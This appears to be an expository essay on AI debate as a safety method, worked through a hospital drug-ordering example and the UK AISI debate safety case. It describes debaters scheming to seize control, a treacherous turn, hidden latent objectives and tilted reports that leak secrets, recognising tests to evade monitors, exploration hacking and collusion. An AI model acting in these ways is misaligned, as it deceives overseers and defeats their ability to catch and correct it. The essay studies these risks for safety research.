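Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, has raised a more extreme worry. Each debater has a reason to trick the debate's operator into running a program that takes over the world, replaces the operator and declares that debater the winner. Each also has a reason to stop the other, but Cohen doesn't find that very comforting. He compares the debaters to two equally good basketball players shooting at one hoop from opposite sides, each trying to score first. The balls may collide above the hoop many times, but he thinks one will probably go in.

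The hospital's contest has 2,250 debates. If each contained one such attempt, and the rival had a 99.9% chance of blocking each one, its chance of blocking them all would be only about one in ten.

Cohen thinks the danger depends on how far ahead a debater plans. An AI that cares only about the operator's next reply is probably safe, but also useless. One that cares about the next million replies would very likely try to take over, and Cohen wouldn't rule it out for a thousand. He suggests starting with a short horizon and lengthening it until the AI just becomes useful, though some subjects may become dangerous sooner than others.

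He also proposes putting the judge in a sealed room and ending the debate when the judge leaves. A debater that only wants to win would then have no reason to persuade the judge to go out and run a program, because the debate would already be over. A debater that wants power for some other reason would still have a motive to try.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, replied that debate is unlikely to be safe unless it is also roughly competitive, meaning that honest answers are about as good as what an AI could produce without that restriction. Debate uses honest debaters to guide training. Christiano argued that if those debaters can't keep up, people are in much the same position as someone supervising a far more capable AI directly, and training could end with an AI that would kill them.

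Cohen wanted to treat the question of whether debate is dangerous separately from whether it is useful, because if it isn't dangerous, people can try it and adjust the rules until it is useful. He also pointed out that two debaters can be as capable as each other without being as capable as every other project's AI. Christiano answered that developers would then have to hold back the AI they were overseeing, and that it wasn't clear how to keep such an arrangement stable.

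They also disagreed about how much time developers would have. Christiano thought if an AI could easily kill people to win a debate, someone else's AI would probably have killed people already for other reasons. Cohen thought the leading one or two projects might be months or even more than a year ahead of everyone else, in which case the safety of their debates would matter a great deal.

Christiano's argument relies on a debater that can win with honest answers, so it doesn't show that two hostile debaters are safe. The hospital would need separate evidence that at least one of A's strong rivals is honest, because A would have the same 450 wins if none of them were.

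## Can a debate show what an AI wants?

The hospital could hold a debate about A's aims instead of inferring them from debates about medicines. One system would argue that A is friendly, another would argue that it isn't, and the doctors would decide.

### Debating whether to release an AI

Chris Leong raised this use of debate in *Debate AI and the Decision to Release an AI*, a 2019 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Releasing an AI means letting it act outside its developers' controlled conditions, which for the hospital means letting A place drug orders. In the simplest version, A argues for its own release, a rival argues against it, and the hospital follows the verdict.

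In a debate about drug doses, A can gain only a win, but in a debate about release it can also gain control of the drug orders. If A wants that control for any purpose, good or bad, it has a reason to argue well, so a strong case for release doesn't show which purpose it has.

Choosing a rival is also hard. A copy of A would have the same aims, so if A secretly wants to favour one supplier, the copy can bring that about by losing, much like the two debaters who gained from the same hidden message. A different system that hopes to get the job itself will accuse A whatever the truth is, though that does no harm if the doctors can check the accusations.

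Releasing an unfriendly AI could do much more damage than turning away a friendly one, so the judge might favour the safer option. Suppose that releasing a friendly AI gains G and releasing an unfriendly one costs L. Release is worthwhile on average only if the probability that the AI is friendly is more than

L / (L + G)

If the loss is 99 times the gain, the hospital must be 99% sure that A is friendly. If it starts out 20% sure, it would need evidence about 400 times as likely to appear if A is friendly as if it isn't. The largest such ratio in the experiments compared earlier was 7.3, for people judging debates about a hidden story. A win that informative would raise the hospital's confidence from 20% to only 65%, and further debates would help only if they brought new evidence. A strict standard also lets the rival win without finding anything wrong, so a friendly AI might never get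 the job.

The rival might also warn the doctors to stop reading A's statements because the next ones will manipulate them. If the doctors obey, they won't read A's defence. If they keep reading and the warning was true, A may win them over.

The doctors could end the debate whenever a debater gives such a warning, and award that debater the win with a fixed probability q. But there may be no good q. Suppose a debater with a false answer wins 24% of the time by ordinary argument, as happened when Khan and colleagues had a language model judge debates. Then q must be at most 24%, or the debater could improve its chances by raising a false alarm. If it manipulates the judge and the other side raises the alarm, it still wins with probability 1 − q, so q must be at least 76% to keep manipulation from improving its chances. The doctors would have to ask for an explanation of the trick instead,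 and rely on tricks being easier to explain than to carry out.

### A coin that nobody reveals

If a question involves something too large for a judge to examine in full, such as an enormous photograph, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small pieces of it. They require that the debaters be unable to fake these pieces. In this context, they remark that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the coin stays hidden.

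In Kovařík and Carey's model, the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. If the question is whether a coin landed heads, and every fact the debaters can reveal is equally likely either way, the judge's belief stays at 50%, so the best answer is 50%.

Suppose the hospital starts out thinking that A has a 20% chance of being friendly. If every available fact is equally likely whether or not A is friendly, the best answer is still 20%, and a perfect judge would end the debate with that number. Real doctors might move to a different one, depending on who argued better.

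A's statements in debates can't distinguish it from A*, because A* would say the same things. The rival therefore needs evidence from outside the arguments. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* explains that debaters trained to win won't necessarily make things up, because they are expected to support factual claims with evidence. Depending on the task, that might be a link to a scientific paper or code that the judge can run.

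Such evidence is easier to find against A than for it. The claim that A is friendly covers everything A would do, including in situations nobody has thought of, so no single good deed could prove it. One clear case of A deliberately harming patients would refute it. A's side can at most show that the rival found nothing against A, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well the rival could search.

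### Evidence that a judge could check

A's past conduct is the easiest evidence to check. If A has placed orders for another hospital, the rival can search thousands of those orders for one where A overpaid, and the doctors need to check only that invoice.

The rival can also propose an experiment. If it claims that A favours a certain supplier when nobody is auditing the orders, the hospital can give a copy of A some fake orders, tell it that the audits have ended, and see what it buys. If the copy doesn't favour that supplier, that is evidence against the rival's claim about A's aims.

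Conduct can still be hard to interpret. A may have paid more because it was careless, or because the supplier delivered faster. The rival has to find a situation where a friendly A and an unfriendly A would act differently, just as only a blue door could reveal what the agent in Hubinger and colleagues' maze was looking for. A's clean record at the other hospital is weak evidence if A had nothing to gain there by misbehaving.

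We can also look for evidence by questioning A about its aims, or by questioning a copy that doesn't know how the debate has gone. This can catch a liar that makes up its story as it goes along. But A* can answer every question as A would. Its copies can follow the same rule without communicating, so they need never contradict each other.

Developers also can't easily train an AI to describe its aims honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that developers can reward true answers about things they can observe. But if they can't interpret a system's workings, they can't see its beliefs, so they can't directly reward it for stating them. They might instead reward true answers and hope this makes the system honest.

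The paper proves that a sufficiently capable system that knows enough about its environment is truthful whenever it is honest. The hospital would need to reason in the other direction, from A's true answers about doses, which it can check, to A's honesty about its aims. Nobody has an answer key for the question "What do you want?", so nobody could have rewarded A for answering it correctly. A might also answer honestly and be wrong, if it is mistaken about its own aims.

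A more ambitious proposal is to let the debaters see each other's activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes while producing its output. This would come closest to revealing what influenced a debater's answer. If a supplier's payment to one debater's developer influenced that debater's recommendation, its rival might find signs of this in the activations.

The doctors can't read activations, and they shouldn't rely on the rival's interpretation. But the rival could predict that A will stop recommending the expensive supplier if engineers suppress a particular pattern of activity. The engineers could then run A with and without the pattern, and the doctors could see whether the recommendation changes. This would narrow the dispute to something they can check, as the argument about the cat narrowed to one pixel.

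However, activations show only what A is computing at that moment. If A* uses a different program for everything except debates, the part that argues has exactly the same activations as A. The rival would need to inspect the whole system, including the parts a debate doesn't use, and work out what would trigger them. That could be as hard as finding a divisor of the 600-digit number, even if the rival was sure the different program was there.

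Even a pattern that controls A's choice of supplier is not necessarily an aim. It could be a mistaken belief that the chosen supplier's drugs are purer. If developers train A in debates like these, A earns a reward whenever the rival finds nothing. A can earn that reward by having no bad aims, or by representing bad aims in a form that the rival can't recognise.

### Winning honestly with another aim

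Suppose the hospital somehow establishes that A is honest. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that an honest AI need not share people's values, since honesty is only one of many things people value. It also argues against Laskowski's (2025) claim that honest AI systems are aligned, and against the proposal by Bengio and colleagues (2026) that honesty is the key property for making powerful AI safe.

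The paper also argues that the rules of honesty depend on social roles, and that the role of AI systems is still unclear. For example, people don't expect a barrister to volunteer the weaknesses of a client's case, but they expect a pharmacist to mention a dangerous side effect. A might meet an advocate's standard in all 450 debates and then fall short of a pharmacist's by staying silent.

Holland and colleagues describe more precisely how a debater can argue acceptably and still serve another aim. Their *task objective* measures what the debate is supposed to reward, which is winning. Their *latent objective* measures some other effect of the debater's statements. They set a minimum level of success at the task, and the debater can choose, from all the strategies that reach it, the one that best serves both objectives together. The latent objective would make no difference if only one strategy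 reached the minimum, but usually many do.

In one of Holland and colleagues' examples, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe. It also wants people to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, though nobody has asked about the cause. It can win by choosing sound evidence about the damage that also points towards poor maintenance. It can do this without breaking any rule, and the verdict can still be correct.

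The main proofs cover the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports probabilities. Honest reports come from samples and are never exact, so Bob has to tolerate small errors. If Alice tilts every report slightly, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the value the computation itself would give. Over enough rounds, the tilts can still reveal a substantial share of the secret.

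The effect may be slow. The amount revealed grows with the square of the tilt, so halving the tilt quadruples the number of rounds Alice needs. Even for the least sensitive computations the theorem covers, the tilts it guarantees are safe for Alice are below 0.05 percentage points. With tilts that small, she would need millions of rounds to reveal much, ignoring constant factors. But in the model she can only adjust numbers. A debater using ordinary language also chooses which facts to mention and how to describe them, which probably gives it far more freedom.

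An answer can also reveal extra information without any hidden aim. Holland and colleagues imagine a program that must find one marked entry in a long list, where one half of the list contains three quarters of the marks. The program looks at random until it finds a marked entry, so its answer is always correct, and 75% of the time it lies in the half with more marks. The answer therefore gives anyone who sees it evidence about which half has more marks, although the program isn't trying to tell them. Likewise, finding extra information in A's arguments would not prove that A meant to convey it.

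As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a run of reports as well as a single one. If Alice's recent reports have all been slightly too high, he can ask the judge to check their average error. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a steady tilt, so checking 100 reports together can expose a tilt about a tenth the size of the smallest one that checking a single report can expose. Under the new rule, an honest Alice with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, and an Alice whose reports have a large enough steady tilt wins less than 1% of the time.

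The judge has to do more work to check a longer run, although Alice and Bob sample no more in each round than before. The guarantee covers steady tilts but doesn't rule out other hidden messages in the transcript. Offering a larger reward for accurate reports might not work, because the latent objective could be worth more to Alice than the reward.

### Good behaviour until it stops paying

An AI with a bad aim might do nothing to advance it during the debates. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for when an AI that behaved well while it was weak starts pursuing its real aims once it is strong enough. Before that turn, we would expect good behaviour from a friendly AI, but also from an unfriendly one that knows it is still weak.

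The same reasoning applies to a system that only wants to favour a supplier. Suppose it gains g from each order it steers to that supplier, and loses 9g if the hospital catches it. If it believes that an order is a test with probability s, steering the order gains it an average of

(1 − s)g − 9sg = (1 − 10s)g

so it should behave whenever s is above 10%. If one order in five is a test, and the tests look exactly like real orders, it should never steer an order.

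This stops working if the system can recognise tests. Suppose it correctly classifies 90% of tests and 90% of real orders. Of every 100 orders, 20 are tests, and the system mistakes 2 of those for real orders. It also recognises 72 of the 80 real orders, so an order that looks real has only a 2 in 74 chance, or about 3%, of being a test. The system can steer every order that looks real and get away with it about 36 times for each time the hospital catches it.

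These numbers are invented, but there is evidence that models recognise tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's system card, or safety report, for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and that, in some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Neither finding shows that the model has a harmful aim, and a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. But good test results are weaker evidence if the model knew it was being tested.

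A debate is especially easy to recognise, because it has an opponent, a judge and a question to answer. The experiment with fake orders is more promising, as long as A can't tell them from real ones. The hospital would have to copy the usual suppliers, prices and mistakes, and perhaps mix the fake orders in with A's real work.

### What a record of honest argument is worth

We don't usually doubt a person's honesty just because a clever impostor could have behaved the same way. People who tell the truth in one setting often tell it in others. Similarly, training that rewards honest arguments on thousands of subjects might produce a general habit of honesty. The hospital might also reasonably think A more likely than A* to begin with, because A* needs some way to behave differently outside debates and A doesn't.

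But an AI's habits may depend on its role. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the same model learned to solve problems more accurately as Alice and to bluff as Bob. Before relying on A's honest arguments to predict how it will place orders, the hospital would want evidence that A's honesty carries over from one role to another.

A's honesty is also better evidence of what it wants when lying would help it win. If A tells the truth because its rival would catch a lie, its honesty shows little beyond a wish to win. The hospital could secretly instruct a rival to let certain lies pass, and arrange 30 debates that A could win only by denying a fact it had been given. A system that only wants to win would be tempted to lie, while an honest one would admit the fact and lose.

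Suppose the hospital's pool of possible systems contains the four kinds in the table. A system that only wants to win lies half the time in these debates, so its chance of telling the truth in all 30 is about one in a billion. The other three kinds always tell the truth, though one of them does so because it suspects a test.

| Kind of AI | Share before the debates | Share of those that never lied |
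|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 20% | 50% |
| Honest, but with other aims | 10% | 25% |
| Only wants to win | 60% | almost 0% |
| Unfriendly, and honest only while it suspects a test | 10% | 25% |

The shares are invented, but they show that an honest record can be evidence that a system is friendly without being enough to establish it. Here the record raises the chance that the system is friendly from 20% to 50%, and more debates of the same kind would hardly raise it further. To rule out the last kind of system, the hospital needs tests that A mistakes for real work. Ruling out the second kind requires situations in which an honest system with other aims would openly do something that a friendly one wouldn't.

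A system that never lied would have lost all 30 of these debates. If A had also stayed undefeated in them, the hospital would have caught it lying 30 times.

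## What must be added before debate supports a claim of safety?

The hospital couldn't learn what A wants from any number of honest debates, so it might look for a more modest claim that it could defend without knowing A's aims. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attempt this in their 2025 sketch of a safety case, which sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that an AI trained by debate is safe enough for one particular job. The details are hypothetical, and the researchers don't think anyone could make a strong version of the argument with current techniques.

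The job is research inside an AI company. One copy of the system, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy discusses research plans with the developers but can't run code, and would need a separate, similar argument. Buhl and colleagues focus on the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking data. They exclude questions that involve value judgements, and assume that the system is not extremely superhuman.

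UK AISI's online version of the paper summarises the argument in two steps:

1. Debate, exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input together give outer alignment.
2. Outer alignment and continued training together give enough inner alignment, as long as the stakes are low.

If the first step succeeds, training rewards correct answers. Good human input makes the final verdicts reliable, and an exploration guarantee is evidence that the debaters have tried the arguments that would win.

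In the second step, the developers keep rewarding correct answers while the system is in use, and hope to fix any bad behaviour before it does much damage. This doesn't show that the system wants to give correct answers. Buhl and colleagues call a system "honest" if its answers are correct, whatever its motive.

### A game that rewards correct answers

To argue that good debaters give correct answers, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that explores every argument and every reply, with a person judging each branch. This process is too large for anyone to run. The developers would have to show that debate gives almost the same answers as the process, and that those answers are mostly true.

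The sketch relies for the first part on prover-estimator debate, which has since been published. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* offers simpler rules for the same class of stable arguments. But the developers would still have to show that the arguments they care about are stable, and the sketch leaves the space for that evidence blank. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving, who helped devise prover-estimator debate, said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

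Even the full process could give false answers. Alice might argue that a drug is safe, using "safe" to mean safe at a low dose in one part of the argument and at the prescribed dose in another. Each part is true, and a judge who sees only one of them won't notice the switch. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it, and combining the two is an open problem.

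There may also be truths that nobody can argue for step by step. A doctor who has seen hundreds of cases of an illness may recognise it without being able to say which signs pointed to it. An AI may have many hunches like this. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* suggests that an AI's advantage over people may come less from computing power than from having learned facts about the universe that people haven't.

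### Can people supply good verdicts?

Judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic mistakes are more dangerous because training rewards debaters for exploiting them. The developers would need to show that people make few systematic mistakes on the questions debates end with, and that the model standing in for those people imitates them accurately. They could test judges on mathematics, where the answers are known, but the results might not carry over to questions without known answers. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

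Earlier experiments may overstate how well human judges will do. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed work in which simple oversight methods had seemed to succeed. It found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes rules for debates where people answer a small share of questions wrongly and nobody knows which. One debater, Bob, may change people's answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any changes Bob is allowed to make.

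Suppose there are 1,000 questions about drug trials and ε is 1%, so Bob can change ten answers. If Alice's case rests on one trial, he can change the verdict on that trial and win. If 30 trials support her and she needs only 16, she still has 20 after his changes.

Wei Dai warned in the comments on the UK AISI post that all the questions relevant to a single dispute may be a tiny fraction of the possible questions. With a million questions, Bob could change 10,000 answers, perhaps including every one about the drug. Alice could then prove hardly anything that depends on human judgement.

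Irving had warned of the opposite danger, that people might be right about 99.9% of the questions they normally meet while the debaters learn to steer every dispute to the remaining 0.1%. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then give no protection.

Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε when so many questions have no known answer. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could sometimes check the judges, and that otherwise developers could raise ε until debate stopped being useful for the job and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". It would base the safety margin on what the developers need from the system rather than on how often people are wrong.

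### Philosophy under pressure

In a comment on the safety case, Dai raised a broader worry about human judgement. Judges in a debate may face questions they have never considered, and people handle unfamiliar questions partly by doing philosophy, which is slow. Dai thinks that people easily accept wrong philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. The split between analytic and continental philosophy seems to be an example. People may still make progress if left to themselves, but Dai suspects that the process "can't withstand much external optimization pressure". Training debaters to persuade judges creates that kind of pressure.

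Irving broadly agreed with the concern. He hoped to find rules under which the outcome of a debate is "uncertain" when its questions differ too much from the ones people answer reliably. Developers could also replace some human judgements with formal definitions that people had checked beforehand. Dai objected that formal solutions to philosophical problems, such as theories of rational decision, often look good at first but turn out to be flawed.

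Irving compared such theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works very well within limits. Physicists could notice those limits before they had relativity. Similarly, AI debaters might know a better theory that they can't explain to us, but still convince a judge that a question falls outside the range where our theory works. The judge would then decline to answer. People would lose the benefit of the better theory, and Irving accepted that this could be fatal if people had to compete with AIs that used it.

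Dai thought that decision theory was in a much worse state than this comparison implied. People can see that their theories fail on some questions, but can't say exactly where the theories are right. If a debate relied on a theory outside its proper range, an adversary could exploit the errors.

Another participant distinguished questions whose answers take a lot of work to find from questions that have no answer, and put ethical questions in the second group. On this view, an unsettled ethical question is not evidence against using debate to answer technical ones. The restriction in the sketch fits this view, since it excludes value judgements. But deciding whether an AI is friendly requires value judgements, because it depends on what is good for people.

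Technical research also requires difficult judgements. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one model shows about another. Experts may disagree about this, and may all be wrong in the same direction. Splitting the question into parts helps if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often they can. They also expect training to concentrate an AI's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them.

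### Has the system tried its best arguments?

Even with a reliable judge, training may not produce good debaters. In 2026 Irving, Pfau and others founded Resolution, a non-profit research organisation. In its founding announcement, they write that a method like debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them. They hope to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training, but don't aim to prove them for neural networks, which are what developers use.

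A perfect record wouldn't be enough to support a claim of safety. Irving said in his interview with 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. Since even a perfect debater only ties with its own copy, the developers should look for a debater that cannot improve, rather than one that never loses.

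Buhl and colleagues divide this task into three parts. A proof would show that near-perfect debaters can exist with a realistic amount of computing. The training record would show that the debaters have almost stopped improving. The developers would then have to show that the debaters' progress slowed because they were close to the best possible play, not because they were stuck.

This last part is the hardest, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the system tries. Suppose an objection would raise Bob's chance of winning from 50% to 90%. If he tries it in one debate in 1,000, training will have about 1,000 chances to reward it over a million debates. If he never tries it, he keeps winning 50% of the time, and the developers see the same results as if there were no better objection.

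Bob may not have found the objection, or he may avoid it deliberately so that training doesn't make him use it more often. Such deliberate avoidance is called exploration hacking. An *exploration guarantee* is evidence that a system isn't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried.

Such a guarantee would also help with debaters that protect each other. If Bob keeps quiet about a flaw in Alice's argument, he could earn more reward by pointing it out. Evidence that he has no way to earn more reward is therefore evidence that he isn't keeping quiet. The developers wouldn't need to know why he might keep quiet, or to agree on a definition of scheming.

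Nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust exploration guarantee. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding Alice fixed and training Bob further. If he can't reduce her reward by much, she was probably playing close to her best. However, the test could mislead developers if Bob is also holding back. Developers could also have a model they trust write many drafts and choose the best, to estimate how much a system should gain from searching harder. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that a solution will require new ways to examine what happens inside a model.

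There is now some evidence that exploration hacking is possible. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold back on chosen tasks. They found that the models could keep holding back through further reinforcement learning, although monitoring could detect them.

A commenter on UK AISI's post argued that a complete solution would be almost as hard as alignment itself. Suppose an AI knows a case-sensitive password of eight random letters and digits. People could check the password in a second, but there are about 200 trillion possibilities, so the AI would practically never produce it by guessing at random. A complete solution would have to ensure that the AI revealed the password anyway. More generally, it would have to ensure that the AI told people anything it knew that they could verify, which is close to having an AI that is trying to help.

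The commenter thought practical measures could still deal with some cases, up to some level of ability. But ordinary failures to explore might be serious too, because the tree of possible arguments is so large. Debaters might also keep improving as long as training continued, which would make it hard to know when they were good enough.

Current systems seem far from the limit. Irving said in the interview that when models argue back and forth, their accuracy drops and the exchange breaks down after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours.

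### Training that continues at work

A system that debated well in training may act differently once deployed, either because its tasks differ from those in training or because it was only pretending. In the sketch, debate therefore continues during deployment. The debaters argue about each answer the agent gives and each action it takes, and the developers regularly retrain the agent on the verdicts.

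Christiano had explained in 2021 why this might be enough. If new circumstances make a system behave badly, continued training penalises the bad behaviour and the system adapts. The developers don't have to predict every difficult situation in advance, but they do have to be able to afford whatever the system does before it adapts. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, considers T decisions, where ρ is the most that one decision can cost and k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect. The aim is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than

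ρk√T

With 100 times as many decisions, this limit is only ten times as high, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. The argument assumes the reward is perfect. It also relies on mathematics for a simpler learning problem than training a neural network, though Christiano expected something similar to hold for neural networks.

Continued training corrects only the mistakes that the debate exposes. A false argument that fools the judge during training will probably also fool the judge during deployment, and continued training will then reinforce it.

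The developers check the agent's final paper more thoroughly. A version of the model trained for this purpose debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate had an independent 90% chance of exposing a false paper, all three of three debates would miss only one false paper in 1,000. But the debates may not be independent, because the same weakness in the judge could cause all three to miss a false paper.

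### Many small decisions or one large one

Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, the system can make mistakes, but it can't seize control or interfere with its own training before anyone corrects it.

Suppose that training keeps A's error rate at or below 1%. The hospital has it place 10,000 small orders a year, and no mistake can cost more than $200, because the staff can return whatever they don't need. The mistakes then cost at most

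100 × $200 = $20,000

a year. If A saves the hospital $500,000, it can easily accept that.

Now suppose the hospital also lets A decide whether to erase the only copy of its patients' allergy records. If A erases them by mistake, patients could die, and retraining A would not bring the records back. A could meet the 1% limit on its average error rate even if it were certain to make this mistake. If it got all 10,000 orders right and only this decision wrong, its error rate would be about 0.01%.

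Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be, as if the agent were a highly competent schemer. They ask how many bad actions the agent would need to sabotage a piece of research. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.5% of them are bad, and sabotage requires 20 bad actions. An average run contains five bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more in one run is less than one in a million.

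But the agent could behave perfectly in three runs and take 20 bad actions in the fourth. The average would still be five per run, but the agent would have sabotaged a quarter of the research. The developers reset the datacentre between runs partly to prevent such coordination, but copies of one model might follow the same plan without communicating. UK AISI's research priorities include finding ways to ensure that the errors left after training don't have this kind of structure.

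Small harms can also add up even if no single run goes badly. Christiano imagines AI systems that can change the world only slowly, but in ways people don't understand, so the situation could get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces". In the research job, the agent might write papers that are accurate but slightly misleading, much as a debater with a latent objective can.

A commenter on UK AISI's post expected the debaters, or the model imitating the judge, to persuade someone to let them out. The commenter thought two superhuman debaters would more likely end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war" than explain difficult truths, and doubted that much time would pass between AI that is good enough to help and AI that is radically superhuman.

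One author agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the argument. People might not keep to the set-up, or the agent might tamper with its own training inside the datacentre. The author was also unsure whether debaters would become honest, but hoped that manipulation would be harder than in ordinary human debates because a debater would lose over a single inconsistency. The author was more optimistic that other safeguards could contain the systems for a while, with debate helping to catch subtle sabotage.

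Souly, Kirk and colleagues have since looked for such sabotage directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, they tested four leading models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed cases of research sabotage. This is encouraging, but a system that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could get the same result.

Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous systems will probably have high-stakes uses. One idea for such uses is to hold the debate before the system acts, so that it can propose several actions and the bad ones can be rejected. This would help with the allergy records only if the debate exposed the mistake, since a rare error that got through would still be irreversible.

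### A narrower claim than friendliness

If the developers could support every premise, they could claim that the agent will probably make too few harmful errors to cause a disaster in this job, as long as they keep training it and maintain the restrictions. They couldn't claim that it is friendly, because a friendly AI would also have to act well in other jobs, after training stopped, and in situations where one decision matters enormously.

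This argument wouldn't justify the hospital taking the agent out of its datacentre and having it order drugs. The agent might then face different questions and be able to do different kinds of harm, and the hospital might not keep retraining it. The hospital would need a new safety case, even if the agent had never lost a debate.

An agent with bad aims could also satisfy the claim if the debates caught most of its attempts to pursue them and the rest did little harm. Buhl and colleagues say it is debatable whether their argument is about alignment at all. It could also count as an argument about AI control, which means preventing a system from doing serious damage even if it tries to.

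The modest claim still depends on all of its premises. If the four main claims in the safety case were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%. Buhl and colleagues suggest adding other arguments, such as tests that tempt the system to misbehave, so that the case for safety doesn't rest on debate alone.

How much this helps depends on whether the arguments would fail together. Suppose the debate argument has a 34% chance of failing and the tests have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous system. If these failures are independent, the chance of both is about 7%. But if the tests fail only when the debate argument also fails, perhaps because the same experts misjudged the evidence for both, the chance is 20%.

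How to combine uncertain evidence whose errors are related is one of the main unsolved problems in assessing AI safety, according to Bowkis and colleagues. Even if each piece of research is sound, apart from the uncertainty it acknowledges, people can become overconfident by treating the pieces as independent. Existing versions of debate have no satisfactory way to account for these related errors.

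*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a different criticism, that safety cases for AI alignment tend to justify a system already built. In established safety-critical industries, a safety case helps people find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. If the hospital followed that practice, then before holding any debates it would ask how an ordering system could harm patients. It would use the answers to decide what A may order without a pharmacist's approval, and revise the case whenever A's job changed.
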